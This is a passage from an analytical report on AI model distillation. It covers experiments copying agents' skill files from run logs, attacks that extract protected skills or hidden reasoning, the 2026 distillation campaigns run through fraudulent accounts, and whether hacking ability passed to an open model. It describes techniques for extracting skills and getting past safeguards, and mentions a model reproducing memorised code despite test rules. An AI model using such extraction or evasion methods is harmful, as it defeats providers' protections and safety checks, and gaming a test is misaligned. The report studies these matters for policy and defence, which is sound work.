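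Rewriting the files took about an hour and $6.32 per task type. The $6.32 covers only the helper model, not the original's run or the computing for the weaker agent. The reported average of 6.34 local runs per task type is hard to reconcile with the method as described, in which even one round of corrections requires 11 runs. Either the researchers counted runs differently, or the first outline was usually enough and corrections were rare. Even if the true cost is several times higher, it is small compared with the cost of developing a specialised service, and a limit on queries would not prevent copying that needs only one query per task type.

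### What the original's run contributed

A strong helper could perhaps have written good instructions without observing the original agent. Lyu and colleagues checked this on five task types that GPT-5.6-Sol couldn't reliably solve without skill files. The original agent was Codex with GPT-5.5.

| Agent | Information given to the helper | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no skill files | none | 7.01% |
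| GPT-5.6-Sol, no skill files | none | 28.29% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rewritten files | its own failed runs | 43.28% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rewritten files | its own failed runs and the original's successful run | 71.27% |

The original's run added 28 points. The weaker agent had already gained 36 points, more than half of the total improvement, from the skill files, the helper and its own failures. The paper's other figures imply that the original passed about 62% of these tests.

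The experiment also doesn't show that the successful run had to come from the original. The researchers tested GPT-5.6-Sol only without skill files. With the files, GPT-5.5 passed about 62% of these tests, so GPT-5.6-Sol could probably have produced a successful run of its own. A copier who already had the files might not need to observe the original.

Other work also suggests that agents can improve a great deal without a stronger agent to learn from. *SkillRevise* (2026) describes a method for revising skill files based on how an agent used them. With the revised skills, GPT-5.5, the strongest agent in that study, solved 53 of the 86 tasks in SkillsBench, up from 31 without skills. Lan and colleagues compared their method, which uses a strong agent's runs, with one that sees only the weak agent's failures. Their method scored between 0 and 12 points higher across the eight settings, although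 the two methods also differ in other ways.

A weaker agent gains little from a stronger agent's successful run if nobody adapts it. When Lyu and colleagues used Trace2Skill to write skills directly from the originals' successful runs, the Qwen agent passed only 29% to 30% of tests, compared with 35% when the skills came from its own runs. *SkillMentor* (2026) also reports that skills learned from a stronger agent consistently helped a weaker one less than skills learned from the weaker agent's own attempts. The paper's explanation is that strong agents have fewer blind spots, so their skills leave out procedures that weaker agents need.

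The effect of the helper's ability is harder to assess. Replacing GPT-5.6-Sol as the helper barely changed the pass rate, which was 70.45% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 73.52% with Qwen3.8 Max. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash was strong enough to serve as one of the originals, so none of the three was a weak helper. Even a strong agent can do worse with skills it wrote itself. When Li and colleagues had three leading agents write their own skills, each scored 8 to 12 points lower than it had with no skills. A copier therefore needs access to a capable model while preparing the instructions, but not afterwards.

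### A procedure or a general ability

The main results come from tasks that suited the method. Lyu and colleagues kept only task types on which the original agent succeeded and the weaker agent failed with the same files, so every included task type had a large skill execution gap. The 45-point average therefore can't be taken as typical of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, let alone of agents' work in general. The researchers also chose only tasks they could vary without changing the goal, workflow, tools or required skills, which favours work that follows a fixed procedure.

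Each test example changed one or two features of the example used to write the instructions. In the task of comparing a PDF with a spreadsheet, for example, a variation might alter an employee's salary, delete some employees, reorder the rows or reformat the numbers. The researchers excluded variations that altered an essential stage of the work. Success on these tests shows that the agent hadn't simply memorised an answer, but it doesn't show that the agent could handle a different kind of comparison.

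Lan and colleagues provide a useful check because they used existing benchmarks with more varied tasks. They had permission to use the strong agent's runs. They rewrote each skill using up to 20 tasks and chose the best version using another 30. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1-mini as the weak agent and GPT-5.4 as the strong one.

| Test | Weak agent, no skill | Weak agent, original skill | Weak agent, rewritten skill | Strong agent, original skill |
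|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% |
| Questions about US Treasury bulletins | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% |
| Data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

On spreadsheets, the rewritten skill closed 55% of the gap that the original skill had left. On the Treasury questions, which require finding the right table in long, untidy documents, the weak agent got just one more of the 70 right than with no skill. Lan and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions can largely fix failures caused by skipped steps, but rarely those caused by a lack of ability.

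Some of the weak agent's gains did carry over to other work. The rewritten spreadsheet skill also raised its accuracy from 44.4% to 69.2% on a separate set of questions about tables. Both tests involve addressing the right cells, evaluating formulas and putting the output in the right place, so habits learned for one help with the other.

The skill that Lyu and colleagues copied is therefore best described as a procedure. It exists only in the text, so the weaker agent loses it when someone removes the files, and other agents can use it unchanged. On five task types, the researchers' instructions for the Qwen agent in OpenHands gave a pass rate of 79.07% with that agent, 72.23% when Gemma 4-31B replaced Qwen, and 84.68% when Qwen ran in the Claude Code harness. To copy a general coding agent this way, someone would have to identify every type of job in advance and observe a successful run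 of each. But for a company that sells one narrow service, such as checking contracts for risks, the procedure may be most of what its customers pay for.

### Protecting the files and the log

Providers find it hard to keep skill files secret. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that users could often get agents to disclose these files. *SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent platforms for scientific work, and every one leaked at least one protected skill.

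A copier can also work out what a skill does without seeing its file. Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Matter*, inferred skills from visible runs. The inferred skills raised success by an average of 6.88 points compared with using no skill. Hua, Xu and Li (2026), in *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, used only ordinary requests and their answers. With the strongest agent they tested, they recovered at least part of what 18 of 21 skills did. A detector designed to catch attempts at disclosure flagged only 6.7% of their requests.

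An agent's skill is easier to reconstruct when its tool activity is visible. In *Daydreaming*, an agent with no skill succeeded in 31.4% of runs, and one with the real skill succeeded in 62.9%. The success rate was 40.0% with skills rebuilt from final results alone and 56.7% with skills rebuilt from both the results and the tool activity. These figures are rough because the test had only five tasks.

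Lyu and colleagues tested four defences against their own method. The first three in the table below protect the skill files, and the last removes details from the log of the original agent's run.

| Defence | Weaker agent's pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 79.07% |
| Instructions in the skill file not to disclose it | 74.12% |
| Detecting requests for skill files | 72.35% |
| Blocking replies that reveal a skill's content | 70.84% |
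| Redacting the log | 68.21% |

None of the defences came close to stopping the copying. Protecting the files has a limited effect because a copier can start from other instructions, such as public ones, and still learn from the log. With only five task types, the differences between the four defences are too small to rank them with much confidence.

*RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) introduced the redaction method and reported much better results. The method rewrites the log before the customer sees it, replacing formulas, thresholds and specialised tool choices with general descriptions. On specialised tasks, agents without skills passed an average of 68.0% of intermediate checks. Reusing ordinary logs raised the average to between 71.8% and 73.7%, while reusing redacted logs gave between 65.5% and 67.5%, no better than having no log.

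The two results are compatible because the agents in Xu's test had only the logs to learn from, whereas Lyu's copier also had skill files, the original's finished work, a record of the weaker agent's failures and a helper to compare the two agents' runs. Redaction can't remove most of those. In another test, apparently on the same five task types, the weaker agent passed 55.28% when the helper wrote an outline from the original's run but didn't compare the two runs in detail. By that measure, redaction removed a little under half of the gain from that comparison.

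Redaction may still be worthwhile, because honest customers seem to lose little from it. Xu and colleagues found that redacted logs kept between 91% and 97% of the final answers, tool names and other details people need in order to check an agent's work. But the logs also kept 29% of the items the method was supposed to remove.

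## The distillation campaigns against American models, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the public information about the large campaigns reported against American AI companies comes from the US government or from the companies that say rivals copied their models. Outsiders can't check these accounts the way they can check the results in the previous sections, where the researchers published their methods and tested their copies.

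DeepSeek was the first company accused. In January 2025, the month it released R1, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. Detailed figures appeared a year later.

### The February 2026 disclosures

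On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; using and coordinating tools |
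| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax, which targeted only agentic coding and tool use, accounted for almost four-fifths of the traffic, and Moonshot's targets overlapped heavily with MiniMax's. This fits the experiments on small copies, in which training on logs of an agent's steps taught weaker models to carry out long tasks, while training on ordinary conversations taught them mostly style.

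Anthropic doesn't define an exchange. If it means one request and one reply, and MiniMax's jobs took about 36 turns each, as Kopiczko and colleagues' software repairs did, then 13 million exchanges would make about 360,000 complete runs. Ludwig and colleagues used slightly fewer runs to bring a weak model close to its original. MiniMax presumably started from a much stronger model and had less to gain. Some of its exchanges may also have been used for something other than answers to imitate, since Anthropic says that laboratories also use Claude to generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

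DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges with Claude, less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. But it also had Claude grade answers, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so even a small number of exchanges could have influenced its training. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

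Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic presents the case as a view of the whole life cycle of an attack, but many ordinary developers also switch as soon as a better model comes out.

OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar activity the same month. OpenAI described attempts to recreate its entire training pipeline, according to Wildeford and Bearman. In a disclosure to the House Select Committee on China, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models". Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Wildeford and Bearman count Google's report as evidence against Chinese companies, but Google blamed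 private companies and researchers around the world.

### Alibaba and the larger campaigns

Anthropic's next report, in September 2026, attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three laboratories. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, which works out to roughly 850 per account.

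Сизов's Ukrainian account of the report, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026), gives a total of almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the report names seven laboratories, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), and that Alibaba targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

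ClawBeat also mentions laboratories that sent their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and others that bought transcripts of Claude's conversations from resellers. A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so Anthropic can't stop it by banning one.

These practices also make the totals harder to interpret. A request that a laboratory passes on to Claude for a customer counts as an exchange, even if the laboratory never trains on the reply. Some employees also use Claude for ordinary work. According to the US agencies' advisory, for example, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for internal software development.

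### The joint advisory and its dates

The NSA, CISA and FBI published that advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, on 8 September 2026. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development.

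The advisory goes further than the companies' disclosures by identifying which models particular copies drew on. It says that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini to improve M2, and that StepFun used several Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding and agentic abilities.

The advisory's entry on DeepSeek conflicts with DeepSeek's release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of those twelve models existed.

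| Model on the advisory's list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't exact product names. They probably refer to the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

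The agencies may mean later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 towards the end of the year. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and GPT-5 to V3.2. Even if they do mean later versions, the stated period is wrong, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025.

Because of the original R1, many people came to believe that a Chinese laboratory could build a leading reasoning model cheaply. According to the advisory, R1 was made partly by copying. But of the models the advisory lists, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one small variant were available in time, and none of these is a reasoning model. They could have supplied useful answers, but not the long worked solutions for which R1 became known. OpenAI had a reasoning model, o1, by then, but it isn't on the list.

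Moonshot's list of sources also includes both permitted and forbidden copying. One source is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, so training on its outputs doesn't require a fraudulent account.

### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, concerns protected reasoning, the record of a model's working that OpenAI withholds from users. The campaign's operators got the model to reveal this reasoning through its ordinary interface. OpenAI says they didn't break its encryption, enter a database or get direct access to other people's stored conversations.

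*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), published by the news site CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. It has since fixed the underlying flaw and tightened its sign-up controls.

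At four prompts per user over the two days, this was tiny compared with Alibaba's reported traffic. OpenAI evidently thought the reasoning was worth hiding, but its value to a copier is uncertain. The small copies trained by Kopiczko and colleagues learned at least as much from short summaries.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it didn't know whether the rest was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence or reasoning for this attribution. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

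A little outside evidence suggests that laboratories may have used hidden reasoning from closed models, but it is inconclusive. The Stack reported that researchers suspected the developers of some open-weight models of taking shortcuts, with the caveat that "there's no proof".

### From suspicious traffic to a trained copy

Anthropic's February post explains its attributions in more detail than OpenAI's does. Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions.

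Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the post to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. But the post describes kinds of evidence without including the records, so readers can't check, for instance, how closely the metadata matched or how many other customers would also have matched. There are good reasons not to publish the records, since they would show copiers how to avoid detection and might expose innocent customers of the same resellers.

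A provider's logs are strong evidence that somebody sent millions of similar requests, and with good metadata they can also identify the sender. But the logs don't show what happened to the replies. To establish that a laboratory trained on them, an investigator would need its training data, a witness, or a recognisable trace in the finished model. MiniMax's timing is suggestive but circumstantial. The advisory states as fact that particular models learned from Claude or GPT, yet for DeepSeek and Moonshot it lists only the models and skills involved, without explaining how the agencies know. The agencies may have intelligence they can't disclose.

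The advisory may not be independent confirmation either. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs. The accusations are still credible, particularly where Anthropic says it traced accounts to named staff, but the evidence that large-scale querying took place is much stronger than the evidence of what it achieved.

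### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The accused companies have said little in reply to the 2026 reports. CyberScoop asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation and published no answer. Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an article about delays to Chinese models. Silence is weak evidence either way, because even an innocent company has reasons not to comment when it faces possible sanctions.

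DeepSeek had answered the older accusation in 2025, when its researchers told reviewers at the journal Nature that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which by then included text written by other AI systems. Their denial covers the original R1, not the traffic that Anthropic reported a year later.

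On 27 July 2026 the Chinese government responded by accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism" and of distilling Chinese models, and warned of countermeasures if the US introduced restrictions, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* (2026). If American developers train on Chinese models, they may have permission. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas Anthropic says the laboratories it accused broke its terms of service.

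Beijing's broader claim that everyone distils is harder to dismiss. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and objects only when a competitor does it without permission. Some developers seem to think they have nothing to hide. *ZGCM-1*, for instance, lists runs by Claude among its model's training data.

### How much Chinese progress rests on copying

The US agencies argue that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Anthropic makes the milder claim that the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Neither claim follows from the number of queries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

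If each exchange returned about 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would have produced about 151 billion tokens. That is less than half a percent of the roughly 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models, so Claude can't have supplied most of what a model like that learned from. But it is about 35 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, and that distillation made them much better at mathematics. Copied outputs could therefore matter a great deal in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason, write code and use tools.

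The Business Times provides some evidence that American models' outputs do make a difference. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

However, this explanation is partial and comes from one anonymous source. The same article says that new US limits on computing power could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Access to chips may well matter more than access to Claude. Z.AI also released another model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

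Wildeford and Bearman want the US to sanction the companies involved, but call the amount of ability that distillation transfers "unclear and disputed". Adding another model's outputs to a laboratory's own training data doesn't always produce a better model, because the outputs and the data can interact unpredictably. Wildeford and Bearman also write that Chinese laboratories make genuine advances of their own. These concessions are more credible than the same remarks from an accused company would be, because they weaken the case for the sanctions Wildeford and Bearman recommend.

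The companies making the accusations also have interests at stake. Cheap Chinese models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic urged the US in July 2026 to tighten those controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Rapid Chinese progress would normally suggest that the controls aren't working. Anthropic argues that the progress came partly from copying, and that copying on this scale also requires advanced chips, so restricting them is still the right policy. This may be true, but it gives Anthropic a reason to attribute more of the progress to copying.

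On present evidence, copying probably sped up Chinese work on coding, reasoning and agents, but calling it "the critical core" is an overstatement. The laboratories still needed strong base models and reinforcement learning of their own. A better estimate would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the laboratories could do.

### Laws, sanctions and courts

The US government began with warnings. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published a memo in April 2026 accusing China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. The September advisory urged American companies to detect suspicious traffic, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

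Wildeford and Bearman proposed two stronger measures. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Foreign organisations on it need a licence to receive American technology, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. The other is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which lets the government impose sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets. The government could also sanction the resellers, because the Act covers those who significantly support a theft. It first used the Act on 24 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, but Wildeford and Bearman write that applying the Act to distillation would require a new interpretation of it.

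Trade secret claims are difficult because American law generally allows reverse engineering. A company may buy a rival's product and work out how it was made, and a copier can argue that it did the same with a model's answers. The fraudulent accounts weaken that defence, since the law treats obtaining a secret by misrepresentation as improper. A court would still have to decide whether anything revealed by answers sold to millions of customers legally counts as a secret.

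By mid-October, the US had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Washington had instead restricted Chinese models through measures such as bans on government purchases. Lawmakers from both parties had also proposed a bill under which NIST would write guidance on distillation attacks, according to an October report, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for Entity List sanctions and for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

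The most concrete new restriction is a Commerce Department licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The rule doesn't prohibit distillation, but laboratories need chips to train on the answers they collect, so it could slow copying along with their other work.

Another option, suggested by Wildeford and Bearman, is private lawsuits against the resellers, who may be within reach of American courts even where the Chinese laboratories are not. Some of the alleged conduct would be illegal whatever courts decide about distillation. According to ClawBeat, the campaigns Anthropic described in September also involved stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys.

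## Whether dangerous abilities pass to the copy

Anthropic accuses Zhipu, also called Z.AI, of trying to copy American models' hacking ability while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu announced the model in August 2026, and anyone can now download its weights. If the accusation is true, copying may have helped give a dangerous ability to people the original models' providers would have refused to serve.

### The GLM-5.3 case

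According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu's researchers used public collections of known software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They first tried to get solutions from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to another American company's top model, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says the researchers switched to these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

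Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges the hacking campaign involved. It counts over 3.4 million exchanges by Zhipu across 17 days in June and July, but more than 3 million of those were in ten days in June, when Zhipu was mostly using Claude to clean up text it had already collected. Opus 4.6 graded the other company's model, so Anthropic presumably saw many of that model's answers in its own logs. As with the other campaigns, Anthropic can't tell from the logs what Zhipu did with the answers, and the link it draws to GLM-5.3 is based on timing.

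Zhipu does not seem to have answered this accusation in public. Its own account of the model dates from the launch, before Anthropic's report. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company said GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that all the gains came from more reinforcement learning and from synthetic training environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had the model practise hacking tasks specifically to get better at finding vulnerabilities. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company nevertheless advertised "emergent cyber capabilities", which makes them sound like a by-product of better coding.

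Zhipu's account and Anthropic's could both be true. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, supply solutions, set up tests and grade outputs. A laboratory could use all of that for reinforcement learning and still accurately say that its gains came from practice in synthetic environments.

### How well GLM-5.3 can hack

The security research company Irregular tested both GLM models on multi-stage attacks in simulated networks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but completed none of the attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. In those scenarios, GLM-5.3 used a foothold in one application to reach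 internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts.

"At least once" is a lenient standard. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An attacker who can easily retry may not mind a low success rate, but one whose failed attempts set off alarms would.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

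Scores for finding known flaws are harder to interpret. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5. But when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, it found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. A model that remembers the original code can presumably spot a planted change by comparison. GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code even in tests that expressly forbade it, and Irregular has seen closed models draw on memorised code too. If Zhipu trained the model on challenges made from public vulnerability collections, its scores on known flaws could rise without it getting much better at finding new ones.

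GLM-5.3 also remains behind the best closed models. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Zhipu's own account, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### Did the originals have something to teach?

The argument that copying spreads dangerous abilities depends on four claims: the original has the ability; the outputs its safeguards allow reveal enough of the ability to learn from; the copy's starting model can learn it; and people can then use the copy without those safeguards.

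American models can hack. Fasano and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. But Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. It says it has seen no attempts to distil that model or its successor, Mythos 5. Zhipu had to learn from weaker models that were on general sale.

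One of those, Opus 4.6, probably could not have taught GLM-5.3 much about hacking, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had already found GLM-5.2 about as good at it as Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed for short, specific tasks, but on longer attacks it ranked GLM-5.2 level only with the older Opus 4.5, so GLM-5.3 may still have had something to learn from Opus 4.6 there. Zhipu could also save work by using Opus 4.6 to grade solutions, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Still, if GLM-5.3 learned to hack by imitation, it must have learned mainly from the unnamed model, and only that model's provider can say how much Zhipu collected from it.

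### Why hacking is hard to withhold

Much of hacking is ordinary programming. A developer fixing a crash reads unfamiliar code, works out which input causes the crash, writes a script to reproduce it, and tries something else when the script fails. An attacker does the same things and then uses the flaw to gain control. A provider can refuse to help with that last step, but if it also refuses the earlier ones, the model can't help programmers or the security teams who need to find flaws before attackers do. Trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

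A copier can therefore collect most of the relevant skills from requests that look harmless and usually are. GLM-5.2 was weakest at completing an attack after a good start, and Kopiczko and colleagues' small copies learned to complete long tasks from runs unrelated to hacking. GLM-5.3 improved at both coding and hacking. KrASIA reports that it ranks second, behind Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, and that GLM-5.2 ranks fifth. If coding and hacking skills overlap, the two would be expected to improve together, whether through copying or practice.

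Fable's safeguards seem to have made a difference, because Zhipu gave up on it. But Zhipu then went to a competitor. If another company sells a similar ability with weaker protection, one company's safeguards may only move the copying elsewhere.

An ability should be harder to copy when the original model refuses to give the answers that reveal it. If the model won't explain how to make a known biological weapon, the copier has no examples of the explanation to train on, and the copy would have to rely on what its base model learned in training or can work out. General problem-solving skill helps with the working out but can't supply a specific missing fact, and Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation added little factual knowledge.

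Anthropic's experience suggests that this protection is narrow. Its biological filters blocked what they were built to block, but by design they let through research on new toxins that had both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted. This restriction would also keep the most useful answers away from most copiers.

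Even when a model refuses dangerous requests in a subject, a copy can still gain some of its ability there. Kaunismaa and colleagues reported in 2026 that training an open model on a safeguarded model's permitted outputs closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous area of chemistry. Anthropic says that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the effect or describe the experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain is large enough to matter.

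### What the copy can absorb, and who can use it

According to the Frontier Model Forum, what a copy gains depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Zhipu had plenty of both. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through Zhipu's system for cleaning up Claude's reasoning. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for two other Chinese laboratories. At that length, Zhipu's exchanges would hold between 8 and 19 billion tokens. Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens, so this is a realistic amount for the later stages of training.

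Enough text doesn't guarantee an improvement, but GLM-5.2 was a good starting point because it could already carry out the early stages of an attack. A much weaker model might need far more help or fail to learn from the same examples.

Once GLM-5.3 was public, its safeguards did little to restrict attackers. The model refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is Anthropic's assessment of a competitor, but Irregular's result is consistent with it. Zhipu had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and at first gave access only to selected security partners.

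None of this depends on how GLM-5.3 got its abilities. Users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them or close their accounts. A developer that copied a model but kept the weights private could still add filters and ban users. Whether copying itself weakens a model's refusals is a separate question.

An attacker who downloads an open model can also download much of the software needed to attack with it. Anthropic says that publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI automate each step of an attack. Attackers who can access the original model don't need a copy, and some of those Anthropic caught had used Claude itself through stolen access keys. But having a capable model doesn't ensure good results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that attackers could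 run GLM-5.2 locally, but that much of the AI-made malware seen so far was poor.

### What would have happened without copying

Zhipu might have built much the same model without copying. Irregular saw closed models make the same kind of progress on its attack scenarios, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The first developers to make this progress had no stronger hacking model to copy, so other training methods must be enough for a laboratory with sufficient skill and computing power. Copying is therefore more likely to have affected when Zhipu released a model like GLM-5.3 than whether it ever could. An earlier release can still matter, because it gives defenders less time to fix their software before attackers have such a model.

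The lag behind closed models doesn't show how many months copying saved, because the gap could also shrink for other reasons, such as more computing power or published research. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but that figure comes from a different set of tests, so comparing it with AISI's doesn't show whether the gap has since widened.

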